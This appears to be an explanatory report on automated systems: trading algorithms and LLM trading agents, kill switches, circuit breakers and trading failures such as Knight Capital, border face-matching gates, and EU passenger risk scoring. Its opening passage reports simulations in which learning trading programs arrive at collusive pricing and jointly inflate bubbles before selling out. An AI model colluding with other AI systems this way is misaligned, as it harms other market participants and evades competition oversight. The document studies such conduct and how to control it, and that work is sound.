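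Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This objection is mostly about the word, since the extra profits are the same whatever the behavior is called. But the word matters legally, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent.

Whether real programs would learn the same thing is less certain. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second, day and night, that is between about eight months and almost 1,600 years. Trading firms often save time by training programs in simulated markets first, but a firm's simulator doesn't contain its rivals' actual programs. Goldstein (2026) acknowledged in slides for a European Central Bank forum that data for studying real markets are hard to get. He also described follow-up simulations in which programs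 that plan ahead inflated bubbles together and then sold out in crash-like reversals. Position limits might have more effect on that strategy, since it requires heavy buying.

### Language-model agents trading live

The programs in those simulations learn from profits and losses. An agent built on a large language model instead reads its owner's instructions and a description of the market, then places orders. In 2026 thousands of these agents traded with real money, though the best record of their trading covers only cryptocurrency and comes from the company that ran the platforms.

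*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts that traded highly speculative tokens for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% made a profit. Fees of 2.3% per trade added to the losses. On a second platform, where most agents used practice money at live prices, the agents made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange.

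On both platforms, owners acted mainly in advance, by moving sliders for things like risk and trading frequency and by writing out a strategy. On the second platform, these settings explained much of what went wrong. The agents' median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was five times in both calm and volatile markets. Losses forced the closure of 205 of 6,400 positions. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held only about 11% of all positions but 62% of those forced to close.

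To make the agents more careful, the company instructed them to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before a forced closure. The agents did this less than half the time, and it made no difference to the size of their positions. Trades with the calculation ended in forced closure more often than trades without it (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues conclude that a limit has to sit in the software that handles the order, where a hard block would be, because the model can fail to follow an instruction.

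A better model may not help much. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 recorded situations and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of the models' decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found in live tests in stock and cryptocurrency markets that the software around the model affected results more than the choice of model did.

That software also determines which of an owner's instructions takes priority when two conflict. On the first platform, the sliders limited trading even when the owner's written strategy called for more. On the second, the written strategy often overrode the sliders, so a sentence in it could make an agent trade far more often than its owner had set on the frequency slider.

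## Stopping automated trading when it goes wrong

Preset limits don't catch every fault, so firms and exchanges also need ways to stop trading that has already started. A firm can stop its own trading with a kill switch, and an exchange can pause trading for everybody. Exchanges usually do this automatically when prices move too far.

### The firm's kill switch

Suppose the fund's execution program miscounts and buys 200,000 shares instead of 50,000. Someone on the trading or risk desk notices and presses the kill switch. The firm's systems stop creating orders and send the exchange cancellation requests for those still waiting, though a few may trade before the requests arrive. The switch can't undo completed trades, so the fund still owns 150,000 shares it didn't mean to buy.

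According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading arm, MiFID II requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Compliance staff must be in contact with the people who can cancel the orders.

Restarting can be harder than stopping, because the firm has to find the fault and make sure it is gone. Citigroup's internal auditors warned in 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor properly when staff used the kill switch and when business resumed. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, reported the warning in its *Final Notice* (2024).

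A stop also has to reach the program that creates the orders, because otherwise the program replaces cancelled orders with new ones. In May 2021 a Citigroup program began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order, which stopped the child orders by 14:45. By then the program had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them came after the exchange noticed. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, so Citigroup's monitoring staff got no alert and saw nothing wrong.

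### Automatic pauses in the market

*Circuit breakers* are rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. The US exchanges and FINRA describe the American system in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). It depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the thresholds for the next day are:

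| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | It stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | It stops for the rest of the day |

Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. Nobody at the exchanges decides whether to stop trading, because people made that decision when they chose the percentages.

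After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange restarts trading with a single-price auction. Since October 2020, futures on the main share indices have resumed trading five minutes before the shares, to give traders an idea of what the shares are worth. A halt doesn't close anyone's positions, and a firm with a faulty program must still fix or disconnect it before trading resumes.

*Price bands* do a similar job for a single share. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, explains that the bands are set around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Suppose that average is $100 and the band is 5% either side. If the price falls to $95, the share enters a "Limit State", and if it doesn't soon recover, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The band follows the average, so it catches sudden moves better than slow ones. A share that loses 1%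 every five minutes would be down 11% after an hour without touching a 5% band.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. The journal article *The Flash Crash* quotes the official account by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, while the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

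At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed the pause for stop-loss orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The futures industry association FIA explains that new buy orders can arrive during the pause, before the exchange matches them with the waiting sell orders.

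Trading reopened at about 1,056.50. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the price then rose to 1,097 within three minutes. In its statement on the official report, CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the recovery. The company built the mechanism, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound to the pause.

The timing alone can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. But they came back while the big seller's program was still selling, which is what one would expect if the market had mainly been short of buy orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The buyers' return was only partial. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon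 returned to normal, but the number of orders on offer stayed much lower than before.

The pause also covered only one futures contract. At about 2:45 a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares, and the market-wide circuit breakers did not stop it. The SEC responded with a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced that rule.

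During the five-second pause in trading, a trader could place an order but could hardly find out why the market was falling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short when important news breaks.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of a program. Unlike the investment firm's program in 2010, which did what its owner had told it to do, Knight's was doing something nobody at the firm wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

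Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into child orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

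Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending child orders for customers' orders it had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

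Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the unwanted trades would have passed it within a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy, so even someone watching closely might not have known how serious the problem was.

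Knight had no procedure for halting the order-splitting system, and its technicians tried to repair it while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC concluded that a second technician's check could have prevented the episode, and that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Elsewhere in the firm, some strategies shut down automatically when they hit a loss limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

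### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another one. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket worth $444 billion, made up of orders for 349 stocks. The trader eventually recognised the mistake, whereas the people who tried to stop the trading at Knight didn't understand its cause.

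The trader then checked one field to confirm the basket's value. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1. The screen displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

The timeline below combines the two regulators' accounts.

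| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors orders from Citigroup's own desks hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, with 18 lines visible, and the trader overrides the soft blocks without scrolling down |
| 08:56 | A second pop-up gives the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicks "OK" |
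| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts work, and within six seconds the monitoring screen shows 284 alerts about large orders, which nobody passes on |
| Within the next five minutes | An index of European shares drops to just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader looks at a risk screen, expecting a positive position of $1.075 billion, and sees a negative one of $800 million that is growing fast |
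| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team e-mails the desk on duty, gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

During the sale, the desk on duty phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. It had the alerts on its own system but didn't connect them with the fall. The separate monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

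### Which controls worked

Citigroup's software stopped most of the basket in stages. Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion because each was for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares. The firm's trading system then rejected seven orders worth $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The remaining 284 orders, worth $189 billion, went to the algorithm. Further checks suspended 242 of those orders after they had begun to trade.

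The FCA counts 58 hard-blocked orders, while the Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block alerts among the 711. Seven orders may have broken both the value limit and the share limit and produced two alerts each, which would explain the difference, though neither regulator confirms this. The seven orders that the trading system refused are a less likely explanation. The system refused them only after the trader had dismissed the pop-up, so they probably weren't in the pop-up's list.

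By the time the trader cancelled, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm. The algorithm was following the volume-weighted average price, so it was spreading the sale over the whole day. This gave the trader almost 14 minutes to notice the error, although nobody chose the strategy as a safety measure. The trader cancelled three and a half minutes after looking at the risk screen. At the average pace, the algorithm sold about $350 million in that time.

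The trader had two chances to stop the basket before any of it reached the market. The first pop-up mixed hard and soft blocks, and reading it all would have taken 40 screens. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because of the missing data. The second pop-up showed the correct figure, almost 3,400 times the intended sale, but the trader still clicked "OK".

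Habit may help explain this. After an earlier incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the first pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors also found that year that managers in a related business weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. The risk screen at 09:07 was different because its figure contradicted what the trader expected. The trader had opened it to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

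Both regulators identify a hard block on the total value of a basket as the main control that would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had never introduced it in London. Citigroup also had a hard block that rejected any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume. It would have stopped every order in the sale, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed the algorithms.

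A third control, which suspended trading in a share after a large price move, had little effect because its threshold was too high. Staff had raised it from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% within days of the incident, cut the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and gave the London desk a $4 billion basket limit.

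That basket limit would have cancelled the $444 billion order, but the limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If someone types an extra zero and enters $580 million, the basket limit won't stop the order, so catching the mistake may depend on the lower limits, the soft blocks and the person who reads them. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million in trading losses and about £62 million in fines.

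### The case against stopping

Stopping can also cause losses. Suppose a market maker buys £10 million of shares and starts selling index futures to protect itself against a fall. If its kill switch cancels the futures orders before they trade, the firm holds the shares without protection, and a 2% fall will cost it £200,000. A market-wide halt can also leave it exposed, since it can't sell the shares until trading resumes.

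A kill switch also withdraws orders that other people may be relying on. If a firm as large as Knight cancelled everything, anyone trying to sell would find fewer buyers, possibly during a panic. A narrower switch does less damage. The Citigroup trader cancelled one basket and left the rest of the firm's trading alone. With a procedure in place, Knight could have disconnected its faulty order-splitting system without closing its other businesses.

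Pausing one market may do little for a related one. On 24 August 2015, E-mini futures fell by their 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. A large fund that tracks the same index opened 5.2% down at 9:30 and was 7.8% down by 9:35, according to the SEC (2015). The prices alone don't show whether the pause limited the fund's fall or added to it, since traders who couldn't sell futures might have sold the fund instead.

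Brugler and Linton found that suspending trading in one share helped to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market was falling, but had the opposite effect when it was rising. Trading in the suspended share did not necessarily improve. The benefit may therefore go mostly to people who hold other shares, while those who want to sell the suspended one have to wait.

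### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker might speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. If the index is down 6% and traders know that a 7% fall will halt trading for 15 minutes, some may sell at once to avoid being unable to sell later. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but those halts are weak evidence for or against the idea that traders sell sooner when they expect a halt. Three came within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after a single second. Index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit on each of those three mornings, so bad news probably explains most of the early selling. Some traders might also have rushed to sell because they expected a halt, but the index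 would have fallen in much the same way.

On 18 March traders had more time to see a halt coming, because the index began to drop at around 10:45 a.m. and didn't reach the 7% threshold until 12:56 p.m. A magnet effect should make the index fall faster as it nears the threshold, but so would worsening news.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the four halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, which were reviewing their own rules with advice from large trading firms. The index never fell far enough to trigger the 13% halt, which is some evidence against a strong magnet effect after trading resumed. On three of the four days, however, it closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the first halt.

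It came closest on 16 March, when it finished 12% down. It had recovered somewhat during the day but began falling again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. A 13% fall could no longer stop trading that late in the day, so fear of that halt can't explain the late selling.

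## Face-matching gates at the border

An exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes while people work out what went wrong, but passengers keep landing when a border gate fails. Gates also differ from trading programs because every decision is about a person, and an officer is usually nearby to take over the cases the software rejects.

### From passport chip to open gate

A traveller puts her passport on a reader, which copies the photograph and personal details from the chip and checks the issuing country's digital signature. A camera then takes a live picture, and software compares it with the photograph from the chip. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) breaks this comparison into steps. Grother works for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests face-recognition software.

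The software finds the face in each picture and straightens it. It converts each face into a *template*, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person, and scores how similar the two templates are. If the score reaches the threshold, the software treats the two pictures as showing the same person. Other components check the quality of the live picture and look for tricks, such as a photograph held up to the camera.

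Picture quality matters because the software is reliable only within certain limits. Grother says a head should turn sideways or tilt up or down by no more than about five degrees. A traveller who glances at her passport may well exceed that, and the gate will then need another picture.

The gate's computer also checks the passport against databases, such as those of stolen documents and wanted people. If the face matches and the checks find nothing, the gate opens. Otherwise it stays shut and the traveller goes to an officer, who may find that the only problem is an old photograph.

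### Choosing the threshold

A *false rejection* happens when the passport's real owner scores below the threshold, and a *false match* happens when an impostor reaches it. Researchers often call a false match a "false positive" because the software has wrongly found a match. For the border agency, the same error is a false negative, because someone who should have been stopped gets in.

As with loans, a stricter threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The gate admits fewer impostors but rejects more real passport owners. The agency running the gate has to decide how to balance these risks.

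Better software makes it easier to choose a threshold. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach, so an agency could set a very strict threshold and still accept him. A 2014 algorithm gave a score that almost half of such pairs would reach, so an agency using it would have to accept almost half of all random impostors in order to accept Lennon.

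An older NIST test of software for boarding aircraft gives an idea of how many travellers a gate might reject. The seven best algorithms recognised at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt, and the best recognised at least 99.87%. The test matched passengers against a database rather than a passport chip. Algorithms have improved since then, but a real gate may have bad lighting and hurried passengers.

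The table applies those two rates, and an invented rate of 3% for a badly lit gate, to 100,000 travellers. Ten of them are impostors carrying the passports of people they resemble, and the gate is assumed to catch nine.

| False-rejection rate | Real owners sent to an officer | Impostors sent to an officer | Impostors among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 130 | 9 | 1 in 15 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 9 | 1 in 57 |
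| 3% | 3,000 | 9 | 1 in 334 |

An impostor will do much better with a passport whose owner looks like him than with one picked at random. Assuming that one impostor in ten gets through is therefore less pessimistic than it may seem from NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, where the threshold for measuring false matches allows only three per 100,000 comparisons of different people.

An impostor can also use *morphing*, in which an accomplice applies for a passport with a photograph that blends both their faces, so that either of them may pass the gate. Grother warns that this risk exists wherever countries let applicants supply their own photographs. Software at the passport office can look for traces of blending, but it does badly on blending methods it wasn't trained on. Detection works across more methods at the border, where there is a live picture to compare.

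### Searching a list of faces

A gate compares one face with one passport. A *gallery search* compares a face with everybody on a list, such as a watchlist, and each extra person on the list is another chance of a false match. If the false-match rate for one comparison is *f* and the list has *N* people, then for a traveller who isn't on it:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

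With *f* at three in 100,000, the chance of a false match is 0.003% for a single passport but 26% for a list of 10,000 people. To cut the 26% to 0.2%, the agency would need a threshold strict enough to produce only one false match in five million comparisons, and the software would then miss more of the people who are on the list. NIST cautions that the formula doesn't fit some search algorithms because they don't work as a series of separate comparisons.

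A second attempt can usually fix a false rejection in a one-to-one check, as Grother told NIST, but a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

An agency can also set no threshold and have the software return, say, the eight most similar faces every time. Then every search for someone who isn't in the gallery produces eight wrong candidates, and only the reviewer can prevent a mistake.

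### Who gets sent to the officer

Grother shows how often one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, confused different men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country. The rate was one in 24,000 for Poland, one in 3,700 for India, one in 2,600 for Mexico, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana.

A passport gate is about 15 times as likely to accept a young Ghanaian using another young Ghanaian man's passport as it is to accept a young Pole using another young Polish man's. The higher false match rate doesn't send more Ghanaians using their own passports to an officer. An agency could even out the rates by setting a stricter threshold for Ghanaian passports, but the gate would then reject more of their real owners.

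False rejections send honest people to the officer, and they depend heavily on the picture. According to NIST, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera that doesn't adjust for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Suppose a gate rejects 1% of one group, who make up a fifth of travellers, and 0.25% of everyone else. Of 100,000 travellers, it rejects 200 from the group and 200 others, so the group accounts for half the rejections. Better lamps and cameras might remove much of this difference. Differences in false matches are harder to fix because they appear even with excellent pictures, possibly because the developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

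Age also affects accuracy. Grother reports one test in which an algorithm searched for people ten years after their first photograph. It missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men first photographed in their early teens. The software was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

In a gallery search, differences in false match rates do affect honest travellers. One algorithm was set to give one false alarm in 500 searches overall, but it gave about one in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for East European men. An officer handling the alarms would see far more East Asian women than their share of passengers, and might wrongly conclude that they are more often on the list.

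### How officers compare with the software

Grother argues that software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained, hurried or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. He gives border control as an example of work under time pressure. He thinks people may still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and when a small feature present in only one picture proves that the pictures show different people.

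Job titles are a poor guide to who is good at matching faces. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, which Grother summarises, trained face examiners were not statistically more accurate than *super-recognisers*, people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. Accuracy varied widely within each group, and four of the groups included people with perfect scores. A border agency would therefore learn more from testing each officer than from checking who had taken a course.

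Picking a face from a list is a different task from checking one passport, with more ways to make a mistake. In a 2015 study by White and colleagues, people reviewed lists of eight candidates. A reviewer could correctly identify someone, correctly reject all eight, choose the wrong person or overlook the right one. Grother cites the study as evidence that judging unfamiliar faces is hard even after software has narrowed the choice.

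### What the officer is left with

An officer who watches six gates, each admitting someone every 15 seconds, has two and a half seconds per person. In the example of 100,000 travellers, the gates admit more than 99,000 people, one of whom is an impostor, so the officer has almost no chance of spotting the impostor by face. The officer may still notice someone holding a photograph up to a camera or two people squeezing through together.

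Most travellers sent to the officer at the referral desk have been falsely rejected. With a false-rejection rate of 0.5%, one in 57 referred travellers is an impostor. If the 100,000 travellers had included one impostor instead of ten, the proportion would be about one in 500, and an officer who handled 50 referrals a shift would meet an impostor about once every ten shifts.

Impostors seem to be rare, though nobody can count the ones who get through. In early 2026 the EU had recorded 12,000 refusals of entry in 23 million entries and exits, according to The Independent's *Warning of four-hour waits at passport control this summer*. That is one refusal, for any reason, per 1,900 crossings, and impostors presumably account for a small share of them. A US border official said in 2020 that face matching had caught 252 people using documents fraudulently, according to Biometric Update's *NIST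 rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition*. He knew of no false matches but wouldn't rule out a handful.

Officers probably miss a larger share of impostors because impostors are rare. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*. After dozens of false rejections in a row, an officer has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The effect also favours gates, because an officer checking all 100,000 travellers by hand would meet an impostor only once in 10,000 people, compared with once in 57 at the referral desk.

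How the agency combines officers and software matters as much as how accurate each is. Suppose officers miss 20% of impostors, again an invented figure. If they checked everyone without software, two of the ten impostors would get in on average. With the gates, the software admits one and the officer wrongly clears an average of 1.8 of the other nine, so 2.8 get in. More get in with the gates because an impostor needs to fool only the software or the officer. If every traveller had to pass both checks, an average of 0.2 impostors would get in, assuming the officer and the software made their mistakes independently.

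They may not, since a close resemblance could fool both, and officers would again have to look at all 100,000 faces. The comparison is also probably unfair to the gates. An officer with 50 referrals has time to ask questions and look at other documents, and will probably miss fewer impostors than one facing a full hall.

### The EU Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) has greatly increased the number of face and fingerprint checks at European borders. It covers short-stay visitors from outside the EU at the external borders of 29 countries and replaces passport stamps with electronic records. According to Politis' *Νέοι έλεγχοι στα ευρωπαϊκά αεροδρόμια*, the border post records a visitor's travel document, four fingerprints and a facial photo on the first visit. The system uses these on later crossings to verify the visitor's identity.

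The system started in October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026, but countries could still suspend its biometric checks until 6 September. The EU had ruled out an extension. It then informally let at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, keep suspending them with no new deadline, according to Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

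Where the checks did go ahead, Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, reported that the time per passenger rose from 20 to 90 seconds, with queues of 150 minutes in Prague. At that rate, five officers handling a flight with 300 such passengers would need 90 minutes to clear the hall instead of 20.

In November more than 80 tourism organisations asked the EU to extend the right to suspend biometric checks. They complained of missed connections and of passengers kept on board until the terminal had room, and blamed too few staff, cramped buildings and unreliable equipment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central system, maintains that the system works fully across Europe, but the agency is suing three contractors over delays in developing it, according to Європейська правда's *ЄС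 судиться із трьома компаніями через проблеми із системою в'їзду EES* (2026). Frontex, the EU's border agency, warned in June that long queues could last another two years, Biometric Update's *EU takes EES contractors to court* reported.

Installing self-service machines does not by itself shorten a queue. In April, only 34 of 156 passengers managed to board a flight from Milan to Manchester. One who missed it said that two officers and one machine had dealt with everyone while about 16 self-service machines stayed closed. Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* included his account and reported that Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports had stopped collecting biometrics for part of a day because of the waits.

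During a suspension, officers still open a digital file for each visitor and log the crossing, but they have to compare the face with the passport by eye. They therefore do this work when the queue is longest and they are most rushed, which is when Grother expects people to do worst. Biometric Update reported that faults have also kept officers in some countries from opening travellers' files. Without a file or a stamp, an officer may not be able to tell how many of the permitted 90 days a visitor has already used.

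The number of officers on duty limits what an agency can do when its gates fail. Suppose a hall's gates handle 1,200 people an hour and reject 0.5% of them. One officer can deal with those six referrals an hour at five minutes each. If the gates stop working and each manual check takes 45 seconds, the hall needs 15 officers to keep up. With only one on duty, the agency has to let the queue grow, shorten the checks or find 14 more officers.

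## Risk scoring of travellers and visa applicants

A border gate checks whether a traveller is the person in her passport. Governments also try to find out, before she reaches the border, whether she might be planning a crime or intends to overstay. Software sorts through booking records and application forms, and people examine the cases it flags. These reviewers have hours or weeks rather than seconds, so they are better placed to make a real decision than an officer watching a row of gates. Whether they do so depends largely on how many cases the software sends them and how often it is wrong.

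### Lists and profiles

Software can flag a traveller because her details match a list or because her trip matches a profile. The list might contain wanted people or stolen passports. The profile is a set of criteria that analysts think point to a crime, such as a one-way ticket bought in cash the day before departure on a route that drug smugglers often use.

EU countries do both kinds of matching with *passenger name records* (PNR), the data that airlines hold about bookings. A record includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, baggage, means of payment and the names of others on the booking. Under the EU's PNR Directive, airlines send these records for all flights between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. The unit may use them only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

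The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the procedure in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a human rights organisation's challenge to Belgium's passenger name record (PNR) law. When the software finds a "hit", someone in the passenger information unit must review it by hand. The unit passes the case to the police or another authority only if the reviewer concludes that the authority may need to act. Officers might then question the traveller on arrival or search her luggage.

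Reviewing a profile match takes more judgment than reviewing a list match. Suppose a Maria Silva is wanted for fraud, and a Maria Silva has booked a flight from São Paulo. The reviewer can compare dates of birth and passport numbers, and will probably know within minutes whether they are the same person. If a man is flagged because he paid cash for a one-way ticket, the reviewer has no such fact to look up. The ticket details are correct, but the reviewer has to judge whether they are suspicious. The man may have booked late because his father is ill.

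A watchlist match can also be accurate but unfair if the person should never have been on the list. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes concerns about border watchlists made up mostly of people from minority communities. A reviewer who only confirms that the traveller is the person on the list won't discover that the person was wrongly listed.

### Why most flags are wrong

Software that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If a million travellers include 100 real targets, software that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 90 targets and about 5,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in 57 is correct, the same proportion as at the gate with a 0.5% false-rejection rate.

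The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of travellers who are targets, *c* is the proportion of targets that the software catches, and *f* is the proportion of other travellers it wrongly flags. When targets are rare, *f* matters far more than *c*. If the software caught all 100 targets, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting false flags makes much more difference:

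| Innocent travellers flagged | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

At ten minutes per flag, 14 reviewers would need about ten working days to check the flags from the system in the top row, and they would spend almost all of that time clearing innocent people.

Real targets may be even rarer. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in a letter before their October 2026 summit that the Entry/Exit System had logged more than 204 million entries and exits. It had also recorded more than 1,750 people whom the authorities considered a threat to internal security. If each visit involves one entry and one exit, that is about 17 people per million visits. With 17 targets instead of 100, the software in the top row would be right about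 once in 325 flags. The comparison is rough, because the count leaves out people whom the authorities missed, and PNR units look for a narrower group of suspects.

Human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by PNR screening software in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, according to a Commission working document that the Court cited.

That is much better than 1.8% and close to the middle row of the table. But the figure combines list matches with profile matches, so we can't tell from it whether one is less reliable than the other. It also counts a flag as correct if the reviewer thought the case deserved further examination, which doesn't prove that the person had done anything. It leaves out targets the software never flagged. The data are also several years old, and the Court has since tightened the rules.

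The Commission's 2020 review of the system was favourable. According to Wahl's summary in the journal eucrim, the Commission argued that the system identified high-risk passengers without troubling honest ones, because only a small fraction of passengers' data went on to law enforcement. This is a fair point about police attention, but it leaves out the passengers whom human reviewers cleared after going through their travel plans and payment details.

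### What the EU Court required

The Court upheld the PNR Directive but interpreted it narrowly. It accepted that screening could help fight serious crime despite the many false positives, because people check the results. It said the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". Manual review is therefore a condition of the system's lawfulness, and a country that let this review become a formality would undermine the case for screening passengers.

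The idea was not new. In 2017 the Court examined a planned agreement to send passenger data to Canada and said that a person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against the passenger, as Chatham House recounts. The 2022 judgment says much more about what this review involves:

- The unit needs clear, objective criteria for reviewing hits, and it must keep records of its reviews.
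- It may not pass on a case unless the review finds grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and it must also hold back a result that it has reason to think is discriminatory.
- Authorities that receive a case may not take a decision that significantly affects someone on the strength of the automated result alone. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, they must give preference to the reviewer where applicable.

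The Court also held that the software may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, so it may not search intelligence files for anything of interest. It also required profiles to take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. Profiles may not use race, religion, political opinions or several other characteristics, even indirectly. For example, a rule that flagged everyone who ordered a halal meal would put Muslims at a particular disadvantage, even though religion isn't one of its criteria.

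The directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined". According to the Court, this rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. EU trading rules are more permissive, since a firm may retrain a model if it tests and approves the result.

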